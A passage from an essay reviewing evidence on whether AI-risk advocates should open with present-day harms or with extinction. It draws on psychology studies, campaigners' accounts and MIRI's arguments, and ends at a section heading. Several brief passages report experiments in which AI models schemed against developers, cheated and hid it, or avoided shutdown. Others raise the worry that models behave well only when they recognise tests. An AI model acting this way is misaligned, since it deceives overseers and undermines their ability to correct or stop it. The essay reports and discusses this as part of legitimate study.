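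Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, less persuasive. They say people have no intuitive sense of such growth and so dismiss the story as unrealistic. This inference is more direct than the one from terror management, because forecasts of AI progress often do rely on exponential trends. But it assumes that people doubt the danger because they expect AI to advance slowly.

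Many Americans expect advanced AI soon. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes a nationally representative survey from 2023. Among respondents who did not answer "never", the median guess was that artificial general intelligence was two years away and superintelligence five. For these respondents, a belief that AI is progressing slowly can hardly be the main obstacle to taking AI risk seriously.

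Opening with a familiar harm would not correct the bias either, since a story about a chatbot doesn't show how fast the technology is improving. It might even do harm, because a listener who assumes linear progress from today's chatbots will expect only slightly more harmful ones. A bridging speaker who takes this bias seriously should spend more time on the growth of AI's abilities.

### Remembering what touches oneself

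The self-reference effect is a finding about memory. In the classic 1977 experiment, people answered a question about each adjective in a list. They later remembered more of the adjectives when the question was whether the word described them than when it was about the word's sound or meaning.

Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to how people engage with dangers. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but a parent can easily imagine losing a child, and adults can remember feeling alienated when they were young. In their survey of five countries, 69 per cent of parents were worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Films such as *The Terminator* help people picture a takeover, but the researchers fear these films make it seem a matter for superheroes and villains.

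The original experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. Someone can remember a warning and not care about it, or care and do nothing. A harm may also be familiar without feeling personal. The Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington, distinguishes the risk workers see to their own jobs from the risk they see to employment across society. A speaker who opens with job loss may be describing something listeners expect to happen mainly to other people.

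Even when a harm feels personal, people may not respond politically. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs's finding in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* is more troubling for the bridging pitch. People who read that AI would replace jobs trusted democratic institutions less, and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI, than people who read that it would create jobs. Because the comparison was with good news about jobs, the study does not show that an extinction warning would have done any better, but it does show that concern about a familiar harm can turn into resignation.

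### Judging risk by the examples that come to mind

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Most people in one of their studies thought K was more often the first letter of an English word than the third. K is more often the third letter, but words are much easier to think of by their first letter.

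This mechanism is the easiest to apply to present-day harms. A widely reported suicide gives people an example to recall when they wonder whether chatbots are dangerous. Trippenbach and colleagues think that Raine's death has made people believe such cases are more common than they may be. They consider stories like this useful for making AI more salient, however rare the harm is. The speaker then benefits from listeners' mistaken sense of how common the harm is, and a listener who later discovers the mistake may also doubt the rest of the argument.

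It is much less clear that the heuristic would make catastrophe seem more likely. A story about a suicide brings to mind other suicides, or perhaps other harmful chatbots. It would make loss of control seem more likely only if listeners already saw both as cases of AI systems escaping human direction, and persuading them of that is the main task of the technical version of the pitch.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a related experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, which Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis. Each person read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, and others gave statistics about the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but those about one person raised it more. In a statistical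 analysis, how vivid readers found the stories accounted for the difference.

Ward's study measured vividness, not how easily people could recall examples, so it does not directly test the availability heuristic. It also compared two descriptions of the same danger. A speaker can reasonably conclude that a story about one child will work better than a figure for how many children are at risk, but not that the story will make anyone worry about extinction. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* notes that existential risks are hard to present this way because they could affect billions of people. That gives advocates a reason to open with a present-day victim, but they still have to move from that person's story to the existential risk.

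### Making the danger feel closer

Psychological distance is how remote something feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. According to construal level theory, people think about distant things in abstract terms and near things in concrete ones. For example, someone moving house may think about a fresh start a year ahead and about packing boxes the day before. Advocates who apply the theory to risk hope that people will worry more about a danger, and act on it, if it feels close.

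A speaker can make AI risk seem closer by choosing a harm that is already happening to people like the listener, as in the bridging pitch, or by giving a future harm an earlier date. Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested the second approach in *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), a survey experiment with 2,440 American adults.

In their March 2024 experiment, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned people to a control group, which received no timeline, or to one of three short texts that dated the arrival of job-threatening AI to 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each text described experts who predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their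 own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies such as limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income.

Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of any of these policies. Taken together, the three groups that had read a text were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group, but their views on policy were the same. Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found 2060 more credible than a claim that mass automation was less than three years away, but they did not test that explanation.

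If credibility is the explanation, bringing the date closer made the danger more immediate but also harder to believe, and these effects worked against each other. This is a problem for speakers who hope to alarm people with short timelines, whether they talk about jobs or extinction. It is also evidence against the idea that reducing distance always increases concern.

The experiment is much weaker evidence against opening with a familiar harm. Every text was about job loss, so Menon and Zhang did not compare a familiar harm with an unfamiliar one. Even readers of the forecast for 2026 had to trust a prediction, whereas an audience hearing about a child whom a chatbot has already hurt does not. The combined result gives the bridging pitch some support, since reading about job loss increased concern. But the added concern did not change policy preferences, which is a problem for the sequence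 that Trippenbach and colleagues propose, in which worry about jobs eventually leads to demand for regulation.

Climate campaigners have tried to reduce distance for much longer, for instance by showing people floods in their own region instead of melting ice in the Arctic. Surveys often find that people who feel close to climate change are also more concerned about it, but the concern may be what makes it feel close. Experiments avoid this difficulty by randomly giving people local or distant examples, and their results are mixed for both concern and willingness to act. Menon and Zhang place their findings in a larger literature on risk, in which making people feel closer to a danger does not necessarily increase their support for policies against it.

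The climate experiments resemble the bridging pitch more closely than Menon and Zhang's experiment does, because they change what people picture as well as the date. They are also an easier case, since most people who hear about a local flood in a message on climate change can see that it is part of the same problem as melting ice. The connection between a chatbot that hurts a teenager and a system that escapes human control is much less obvious, so the speaker has to explain it.

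## What advocates report from conversations and campaigns

Some advocates say that listeners connect present faults to catastrophe with almost no help. Others have tried to recruit people through present-day harms and given up. All of them have a stake in the outcome, and none compared two openings on similar audiences. But their accounts cover whole conversations and campaigns, while most of the psychological experiments tested a single message.

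### Engineers who supply the ending themselves

*On presenting the case for AI risk* (Englander, 2022) gives the most favourable account of a bridging pitch. Aryeh Englander, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, spoke mostly to engineers whose work had possible uses in the military, space exploration and public health. Other people kept telling him how hard it was to make anyone care about AI risk. This puzzled him, because he could recall almost no resistance.

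He starts with the faults of current systems, including specification gaming, harmful side effects, unreliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, and the difficulty of testing a system or seeing how it reaches its answers. He also covers attacks by adversaries and the pressure on competitors to cut corners on safety. He adds only at the end that the same problems could be catastrophic in much more powerful systems.

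Many listeners reach Englander's conclusion before he states it. He sometimes then gives reasons not to worry, such as that nobody would be stupid enough to deploy a really powerful system without safeguards. Listeners usually reject this themselves. They look incredulous, mention times when institutions failed to cooperate, or say they have seen that movie and "it didn't end well". When a commenter objected that engineers fix such failures along the way, Englander replied that he raises points like this one himself before arguing against them. He leaves out philosophy and the importance of the distant future unless someone brings them up.

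This is rare evidence about the full sequence from near harms to far ones. Englander called it anecdotal and not fully thought through, and he offered several explanations for his success. One is that people have ready replies to science fiction and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI, but don't reach for those replies when they hear about present faults. Another is that he mainly wanted engineers to do more about the safety of today's AI. That makes the lack of resistance less impressive, because an engineer can agree to test current systems more carefully without challenging a closing remark about catastrophe.

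Englander also thought his listeners were unusually receptive because they knew that nobody would deploy their systems unless they were extremely reliable. He expected researchers at a commercial start-up to be harder to persuade. If the US military does refuse to deploy unreliable systems, as colleagues told Englander, that counts against the pitch, because it is the kind of caution that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to keep AI accidents manageable.

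Englander remembered almost no real pushback except when he led with long-term concerns, or when listeners already knew the arguments and dismissed them as fear-mongering. This is the closest thing to a comparison in his account, but the topic and the listeners differed as well as the order. He also did not always start with current systems. His 70-slide deck, *Potential Risks From Advanced AI*, covers current systems before future ones, but it begins with an overview that mentions terrorism and totalitarianism.

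Listeners who agree may also accept less of the argument than the speaker hopes. A sceptic who read *On presenting the case for AI risk* on the forum LessWrong replied that they had realised from the post that they disagreed with Yudkowsky, not with the idea that AI is hard to align. They still expected gradual progress and found it implausible that a machine could take over before engineers, courts or armies responded. Englander's engineers may likewise have accepted that the problem was serious without expecting extinction.

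Advocates can avoid science fiction without mentioning present-day harms. In *Effective persuasion for AI alignment risk*, a self-described average person recalled taking the subject seriously after reading an argument built on assumptions that most readers already hold. The writer thought that talk of machines turning the world into paper clips probably puts people off. Some of Englander's success could therefore come from leaving out science fiction rather than from starting with present-day harms.

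### Agreement without action

A commenter on Englander's post also found that most people accept the case for AI risk when a speaker presents it this way. As far as the commenter could tell, though, only people already involved in effective altruism had changed what they did as a result. The commenter still saw some value in listeners who are glad someone else is working on the problem, since such people help make ideas mainstream. This is of little use, however, to a speaker who wants listeners to take a particular action.

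Englander replied that he had seen people become more interested in joining or promoting AI safety projects, and that his talks helped create a culture of safety, but he gave no numbers. The two may also have been judging success differently, because a project to make a current system more reliable would count for Englander but might do nothing about catastrophic risk.

Agreement and action need to be measured separately because agreeing takes a listener almost no effort, while acting takes time or money or puts their reputation at risk. Suppose that, out of 100 listeners, a bridging pitch persuades 90 and two of them volunteer, while an extinction-first pitch persuades 30 and four of them volunteer. An exit survey would favour the bridging pitch, but a campaign that needed volunteers would do better with the extinction-first pitch. These numbers are invented, and the result could just as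 easily go the other way.

Another commenter worried about moral licensing, in which people who have done one good thing feel entitled to be less careful elsewhere. A company might respond to Englander's talk by setting up a team to work on biased algorithms, then feel safe enough to take more risks. The commenter thought the team would probably be an improvement if the company would otherwise have no safety team, but a loss if it replaced one that studied how models work internally.

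### An organiser who changed course

PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. One organiser at PauseAI Global used to believe that campaigners could recruit people through present-day harms, and that these people would later come to care about extinction. The organiser compared this to veganism, which some people take up for the environment before they come to care about animals. This approach seemed more efficient than starting with extinction because more people would listen to other concerns.

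Recruiting people this way was harder than the organiser had expected. The administrators of a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody acted on it. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention. In a comment under Soares's essay, the organiser said that after about a year of thought they had concluded that PauseAI should lead with the threat of extinction in everything it does.

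The organiser still protests about current events. PauseAI demonstrated against Google DeepMind for breaking commitments made at an AI summit in Seoul, although the organiser doubted that humanity's survival depended on them. In their signs, speeches and a comic sketch, the protesters presented extinction as a major reason to care whether the company kept its commitments.

The organiser had believed in the strategy, which makes the admission that it failed more credible. But readers of Soares's essay were a sympathetic audience for that admission, and the organiser never found out why the campaigns failed.

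No artists joined, so PauseAI could not observe whether people who join over copyright later start to worry about extinction. The organiser also did not describe trying an extinction message on the same group, and it might have done equally badly. Finally, material passed on in a Facebook group is easier to ignore than a talk by a colleague.

### Briefing lawmakers about extinction

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, says in its *2025 Impact report* that it tells lawmakers what is at stake "without mincing words". García Martínez (2025), one of its policy advisers, describes the method in detail in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, and reports having briefed more than 70 members of the British and devolved legislatures by May 2025. Most knew little about AI beyond using a chatbot for basic tasks. One staff member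 thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

García Martínez begins conversations with politicians by showing them the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* and the list of people who signed it. García Martínez does this rather than simply assert that AI could cause extinction, because a listener would ask how, and an unknown campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Some politicians are surprised or uncomfortable to find the heads of AI companies among the names. García Martínez admits to having felt the same and asks what could be worrying these people.

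García Martínez next explains that developers train AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they do not really understand how the systems work, and that developers are making these systems increasingly autonomous. García Martínez waits until after this explanation to cite experiments in which current models schemed against their developers. Comparisons with bridges, medicines and aircraft support the case for proving that a system is safe before releasing it. Finally, García Martínez asks the politician to back ControlAI's campaign publicly.

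This nearly reverses the bridging pitch, since extinction comes early and present failures serve as evidence for it. Politicians and their staff who first saw ControlAI's campaign statement said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met by May 2025 signed. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the total had passed 100 by February 2026.

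The prediction that nobody would sign was clearly wrong. But the wording of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* makes signing easier than it sounds, because even a politician who thought extinction very unlikely could honestly sign all of it. It mentions extinction only to report that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority, which is true whatever the signatory believes. The statement also praises specialised AI for science and medicine, describes superintelligence as a threat to security, and asks the government to deliver the regulation it promised.

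*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the fullest outside assessment of the campaign. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and they disclosed this conflict of interest. They counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster, and calculated that ControlAI was recruiting about 94 politicians a year with roughly three people. Zero Hour, a climate campaign they considered the closest match, recruited about 45 a year. The two campaigns cover different subjects, so this comparison cannot show whether ControlAI would have done better or worse by opening with deepfakes or jobs.

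The total also overstates what the pitch achieved. About 48.5 per cent of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Even if all 160 or so meetings had been one-to-one with such politicians, they would account for only about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so must have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. García Martínez similarly reports that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread through colleagues' introductions and messages from constituents. The early rate of one in three is therefore the better guide to what a briefing can do.

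Present-day harms may have helped as well. García Martínez thinks that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate and to look into AI more deeply. If so, this was a modest case of spillover, in which a familiar harm made them more willing to hear about extinction. Familiar harms could also discourage people. Some politicians saw the damage from social media as a reason to act early on AI, while others said that a society unable to keep videos of suicides off the internet had no hope of controlling something as powerful as AI.

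Unlike Englander, ControlAI can point to actions its listeners took afterwards. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of its supporters, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban superintelligence (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister to back it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October another supporter prepared to call for binding rules during a Commons debate (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). A bill and a speech commit a politician to much more than a signature does, though bills of this kind very rarely become law.

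By then, politicians had other reasons to pay attention. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that a growing number of American lawmakers were calling for regulation after Anthropic researchers warned of extinction in September. News like this makes it harder to credit the September letter to ControlAI's briefings. It does not count against talking about extinction, since the researchers' warnings were about extinction.

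### What the organisations tell their supporters

ControlAI advises its supporters to use almost the opposite order when they talk to friends. Its *Talking to friends and the public* recommends finding out what already matters to the person, describing what AI can do today, moving to near-term concerns and only then introducing longer-term risks. It suggests the example of facial recognition, which began as a convenience and became a tool of mass surveillance. It recommends this caution because a speaker can easily sound like someone who has read too much science fiction.

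This isn't necessarily inconsistent. García Martínez warns campaigners never to change their message to please a particular party, but they can present the same message to a friend and a legislator in a different order. ControlAI also gives supporters alarming quotations from Hinton and the heads of AI companies to use with friends. But its evidence of success comes from politicians who heard about extinction early, so it can't show that the gentler order works on friends.

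The Center for AI Safety goes furthest in using present worries to introduce AI risk. It suggests that people who worry about unemployment are often worried about losing control over their lives, which a speaker can connect to human disempowerment. Worries about bias may reflect a concern that AI will not learn what people want it to learn, and worries about misinformation may reflect a distrust of AI as a source. A speaker can use these interpretations to move the conversation forward, but they may be wrong about the listener. Someone who fears losing a job may simply be worried about the rent, and will notice if the speaker keeps changing the subject. The Center does advise listening first, and warns that people shut down when a speaker treats them as potential converts.

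PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* addresses both present and future harms. It tells supporters to say that deepfakes, job losses and surveillance will get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and to approach trade unions because their members' jobs are at risk. It also tells them to avoid "tactical self-censorship", which means hiding how worried they are in order to seem credible. This advice is compatible with both the kind of recruitment that the PauseAI organiser gave up on and the blunter approach that the organiser now prefers.

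All of these organisations recommend using plain language and offering some grounds for hope. PauseAI wants its supporters to show fear and anger, but ControlAI tells its own to appear calm and reasonable, especially with sceptics. None of the guides includes a test of its advice.

### Audience, selection and memory

The accounts may conflict partly because the audiences were so different. Engineers deal with faulty systems at work, and Englander asked them to extend a familiar line of thought. Artists who were angry about copyright may have seen a pause in AI development as an indirect way to protect their income. Legislators take public positions as part of their job, and García Martínez brought them polls showing that voters wanted regulation. The speakers also asked for different things: more care with current systems, support for a pause, or a signature.

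Selection probably makes the successes look larger than they were. ControlAI wrote to many politicians who had shown no interest in AI, but its success rate covers only those who agreed to a meeting. Politicians who set aside 45 minutes for one are likely to be more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation. Advocates whose conversations go badly also have less reason to publish advice about them, although the PauseAI organiser did.

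Englander relied on memory, and a speaker is less likely to remember a silent listener who left unconvinced than a lively exchange. Politeness can also hide disagreement. García Martínez says parliamentarians will not tell a visitor that a briefing was stupid or a waste of time, so ControlAI looks for signs such as introductions to colleagues, offers to sponsor events and public support. García Martínez also warns that a complicated argument can persuade someone in the room who soon forgets it. A politician's signature remains on a public list, but Englander did not report later asking his engineers whether they still worried about catastrophe.

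## The argument for naming extinction first

Some of the firmest opponents of softer openings fear catastrophe as much as the people who use them. They think an advocate who believes AI could kill everyone should say so at the start. Soares argued this at length in 2025, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. By courage he means naming what one believes is the real problem, which a speaker can do politely and without claiming certainty.

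Soares was mainly criticising policy advocates, especially in Washington, who fear superintelligence but talk to officials only about tamer dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons. His arguments apply fully to pitches that stop at a lesser danger, but only partly to those that open with chatbots and finish with extinction, because these do eventually name the real problem. He offers no evidence comparing the two kinds of pitch.

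### Evidence that fitted both sides

At a dinner in late 2024, Soares encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that the process could start in as little as three years. The story shows that advocates can underestimate a listener, but the official already believed in the danger.

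Soares's better evidence is the response to his book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one a qualified statement, and one had no time. Most of the elected officials and people working in AI they asked declined to comment, though some officials praised the book in private. So respected people will publicly endorse a blunt message, but a milder book might have attracted as many endorsements.

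The endorsements mattered to Soares partly because of an older argument about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies, roughly, to file annual safety reports. He advised friends who were drafting the bill to say openly that AI threatened extinction and to propose rules strong enough to deal with that threat. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, but Soares thought the mild message had failed, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as if it concerned an ordinary young industry.

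Soares admits that these events could not settle the disagreement, because both friends could explain them. An outcome favours one theory over another only if it was more likely under that theory. If both friends had put the chance of a veto at 60 per cent, the veto should not have changed either one's mind. The endorsements were more informative because the drafter had not expected them, and they were "slightly breaking" the drafter's picture of the Overton window, the range of positions considered respectable in politics. Suppose such endorsements had a 20 per cent chance under the drafter's theory and a 40 per cent chance under Soares's. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should then favour Soares's by two to one.

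The drafter did not go that far, and still doubted that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. Soares remembers expecting that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he concedes that this may be hindsight. Replying to Soares, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris attributed the new mood in Washington almost entirely to progress in AI. Soares answered that officials had been receptive since he began meeting their staff in the summer of 2023.

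### Attention to the wrong problem

An advocate who talks about a lesser danger may win a remedy for only that danger. Soares thinks SB 1047 gave people the impression that annual reports would mostly deal with the danger from AI. A speaker who starts with present-day harms and moves on to extinction runs the same risk with any listener who stops following halfway.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worries about a similar mistake. He fears that alarming incidents will make people anxious about AI, developers will train their systems to stop misbehaving, the incidents will become rarer, and everyone will relax. But the training may only have taught the systems to misbehave when nobody would catch them. People who were worried only because of the incidents would then have no reason to stay worried. The better scores of Anthropic's newest models could reassure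 people in the same way, although the models may just be recognising when they are being tested.

This objection is strong against opening with job losses or data centres, because a government could solve either problem without reducing the risk of losing control of AI. It is weaker against the technical version of the pitch, in which the small failure and the large one share a cause. Soares's own experience supports that version. He found that stories about AI cheating and hiding it, and experiments in which AI sometimes avoided being shut down, persuaded officials at least as much as the growth in AI's abilities did. MIRI (2024), in its *2024 Communications Strategy*, declined to build such demonstrations itself. It thought nobody could demonstrate the abilities it feared most until it was too late, but it welcomed other people's demonstrations of lesser abilities.

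### Embarrassment and confidence

Soares also argues that if an advocate seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful. He suspects that many advocates have mistaken their own discomfort for evidence that the message would go badly. He would ask a dismissive listener what they know that the Nobel laureates and the heads of the AI companies do not.

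This advice is about how to speak, and it does not settle what to say first. A commenter who disagreed with much of Soares's essay still endorsed the advice, adding that the confident statement could be that the threat is real and society should do much more about it, rather than that everyone will die. A speaker can also be confident when talking about harm to teenagers. Embarrassment damages a bridging pitch when it is the speaker's reason for leaving extinction until last, as with someone who talks easily about deepfakes for twenty minutes and then mumbles the final line.

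Shlegeris warned against the opposite error, treating a disputed claim as obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and they will find it harder to say what puzzles them. He prefers to state his concerns plainly and signal which ones people may find strange. He has found it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that it might want to take what belongs to us.

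That seems to favour starting with the easier claim, but Karnofsky describes how this can go wrong. Someone tries to convince a friend that AI will be very powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend takes in only the first part and rushes to help the country they favour build it first. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several significant cases, which he does not identify, and he worries most about national security officials. An extinction-first pitch could fail in the same way if the listener hears only that AI will be a decisive weapon.

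### When the motive comes out

MIRI's strategy document says that audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them. Soares adds that an advocate who warns officials about bioweapons this year will have less credibility next year, when the message becomes that everyone is going to die.

Andrew Ng, who opposes both kinds of pitch, provides some support for this. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he said he respected the intellectual honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He objected to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. An advocate who picks an opening because it tested well, and publishes the test, gives critics like Ng evidence for that objection. But people who sincerely warn of extinction gained little beyond his respect, since he was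 also glad that the AI community had "beat back" the extinction argument.

Advocates who are open about their larger motive may still be accused of hiding it. In early 2026 the Utah legislature considered HB 286, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to review both catastrophic risks and harms to children before releasing new products, according to Deseret News (2026). Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, argued for it with the story of a teenager's suicide. Although the bill openly covered catastrophic risks, The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a hostile piece in a partisan newsletter, called the child-safety framing "window dressing" and pointed to links between the bill's supporters and effective altruism.

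ControlAI's history is closer to a real test. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan behind its parliamentary briefings, recalled in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that the group began with short campaigns, including one on deepfakes, before it raised the money to concentrate on extinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the deepfakes campaign had exaggerated the problem, and guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and said its arguments were in the accompanying report. ControlAI lost some goodwill among people who share its fears, but more than 100 lawmakers went on to support its extinction campaign. It is unclear whether any of them knew about the deepfakes campaign.

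Naming extinction does not guarantee trust either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that when AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see the warnings as hypocrisy or marketing. An independent campaigner does not face that suspicion, whichever harm they mention first.

### Support for drastic measures

MIRI wants the major powers to halt frontier AI development worldwide. Its communications manager wrote that governments will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if policymakers understand that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children. Otherwise, the manager argued, the usual bargaining will reduce any proposal to an ineffective compromise. MIRI called this probably its most important reason for speaking bluntly.

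The argument is plausible because measures far short of a halt would usually satisfy people who join over a nearer harm. A family living beside a proposed data centre, for instance, may be content if the company builds it in the next county. An industry that wanted to split such a coalition could offer each group its own remedy. The PauseAI organiser who gave up on recruiting artists had hoped their concerns would broaden before this happened.

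However, some drastic proposals don't need supporters who fear extinction. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported in 2026 that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a federal ban on building data centres until Congress passed other legislation. They described it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", but someone who cared only about electricity prices could support it just as firmly. The ban is still only a bill, and even if passed it would fall well short of what MIRI wants.

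Support won by talking about extinction may also be shallow. A commenter on Alfour's essay looked up five MPs picked at random from ControlAI's supporters. One had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing on AI or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and the effect of data centres on the climate. Five internet searches are weak evidence, but they suggest a politician can accept the extinction argument and then go back to working on nearer harms.

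How much any of this matters depends on what the advocate is asking for. As Stix and Maas argued, a testing requirement can pass with the votes of people who want it for different reasons. One reason MIRI gave for its approach was that many organisations were already building coalitions and trading compromises, while almost nobody was speaking candidly. That is a good reason for some advocates, but not all, to name extinction first.

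### Beginning, omitting and misstating

The harshest moral charge came earlier, when Leahy and Alfour (2023) wrote in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention. They were angry with people who privately wanted to stop the race towards human-level AI but publicly promoted "responsible scaling policies", under which companies set their own safety conditions for continuing.

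One commenter thought the definition was too broad, because someone who never mentions taking a weekly iron supplement leaves acquaintances with a false belief, yet nobody would call that a lie. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that many of the accused did not hold the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. He roughly estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at 35 per cent, or 25 per cent if an American executive order paused the scaling-up of models in 2024. A good regulator could lower it to 5 per cent, and a full international halt of ten years or more to 3 per cent. Someone with those beliefs can campaign for a regulator rather than a halt without hiding anything, because the halt would lower the risk by only two more percentage points and be far harder to achieve.

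Choosing where to begin, omitting one's main reason and misstating it are three different things. Nobody has to open with their conclusion, and most teachers don't. Englander only chooses where to begin his talks. His engineers hear about catastrophe before they leave the room, so they can reject that conclusion and still use the advice about testing.

In the recruitment version, a campaigner invites parents to a meeting about chatbots and plans to bring up extinction months later, if at all. Much of this is omission. The policy version also involves omission when an advocate backs a chatbot law mainly because it might one day restrain more dangerous systems, without saying so. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay described policy staff who feared an AI takeover most but talked about bioweapons. The commenter did not call this lying, since the staff also believed in the danger of bioweapons,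 but found it disturbing that officials might never hear the more serious warning from the people advising them. Omission is easier to defend if the campaigner would care about the nearer harm anyway, and harder if people give money or time that they would have withheld had they known the reason.

A speaker misstates the reason by telling parents that chatbots are the main worry when they are not, or by exaggerating a minor harm because it moves people. The same commenter proposed that an advocate who is asked directly about the risk of a takeover has lied if their answer makes it sound smaller than they believe it is. This test is hard to apply when an advocate claims not to know the risk, which is an honest answer if true. When a senator asked Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, how great a risk human-level AI posed, Matheny said he did not know and recommended rules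 that would help in any case. One commenter thought the answer misrepresented Matheny's beliefs, and another thought it a stretch to call it lying.

Soares judges a pitch by whether the speaker has conveyed the core of the situation and how dire they think it is. A pitch that moves from present-day harms to extinction can meet that standard, but only if it gives extinction enough weight. A speaker who spends most of an hour on biased hiring software and one sentence on extinction has mentioned their main concern but left the audience thinking it is minor. Soares also has no objection to working on nearer harms with a politician who has heard the larger worry and disagrees.

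### Side roads

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), by a technology founder new to the field, replies that putting present-day harms first is a way of teaching. A parent who starts paying attention to AI companions may learn why nobody can make these systems reliably safe for children, and then see what that implies elsewhere. The founder calls this a wager. The essay accepts that extinction was the right subject for ControlAI's meetings with parliamentarians, so it disagrees with Soares mainly about how to address the general public.

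Karnofsky wants listeners to understand why an AI system might develop dangerous aims and turn on the people who built it, and why a system that behaves well under testing may not be safe. He doesn't want advocates to settle for the broadest and most agreeable version of the message, such as that AI could harm society, or to shout that AI is the biggest deal ever. He recommends concrete examples, as long as simplifying them doesn't remove the part that matters. By that standard, a model that games its reward is a good example to open with, but a data centre is a bad one because it doesn't show how AI systems behave.

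Sherman's defence of taking "side roads" is more practical. He said in Transformer that people in AI safety who refuse to take them are "not getting anywhere". He thinks the task is to persuade people that they can make a difference, not that superintelligence is bad. He is open about fearing extinction most, so he can't be accused of hiding his motive. But it was a warning about extinction that drew him to the issue. He was a television producer who knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone on Earth would die.

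Starting from present-day harms may also lead people to a different goal. McCoy, of Humans First, told Transformer that worries about jobs and surveillance are symptoms of the same disease that extinction campaigners are fighting, which he described as billionaires gathering power without any check. If that is the problem, making the companies answer to the public would solve it. But an elected government could also build a system that it couldn't control. Leicht's fear that a popular movement would drop extinction altogether amounts to a fear that its members would be satisfied once the companies answered to the public.

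Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic did not start with present-day harms. Fortune (2026) attributed its spread partly to its confident tone, as Soares would have predicted. The article also noted that the attack on Hugging Face had just given people a tangible example of AI going rogue, and that anxiety about jobs and data centres was already growing. A second article in Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's warning with earlier ones that had less effect, including an estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 10 to 20 per cent. That estimate was also blunt, so bluntness cannot fully explain the difference. Nearer harms may have prepared the public for Coxon's warning.

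## Studies that compare messages by theme

Advocates who argue about whether to open with extinction have mostly relied on their own experience with audiences. Two studies have compared the themes more systematically. In one, Americans chose between short messages. In the other, British adults read arguments about different harms and then had a chance to act. Extinction came last in both studies. However, neither study tested a bridging pitch. Each message or argument covered only one kind of harm, and neither study checked whether people drawn in by a present-day harm later accepted the case for a more distant one.

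### Choosing between 18 messages

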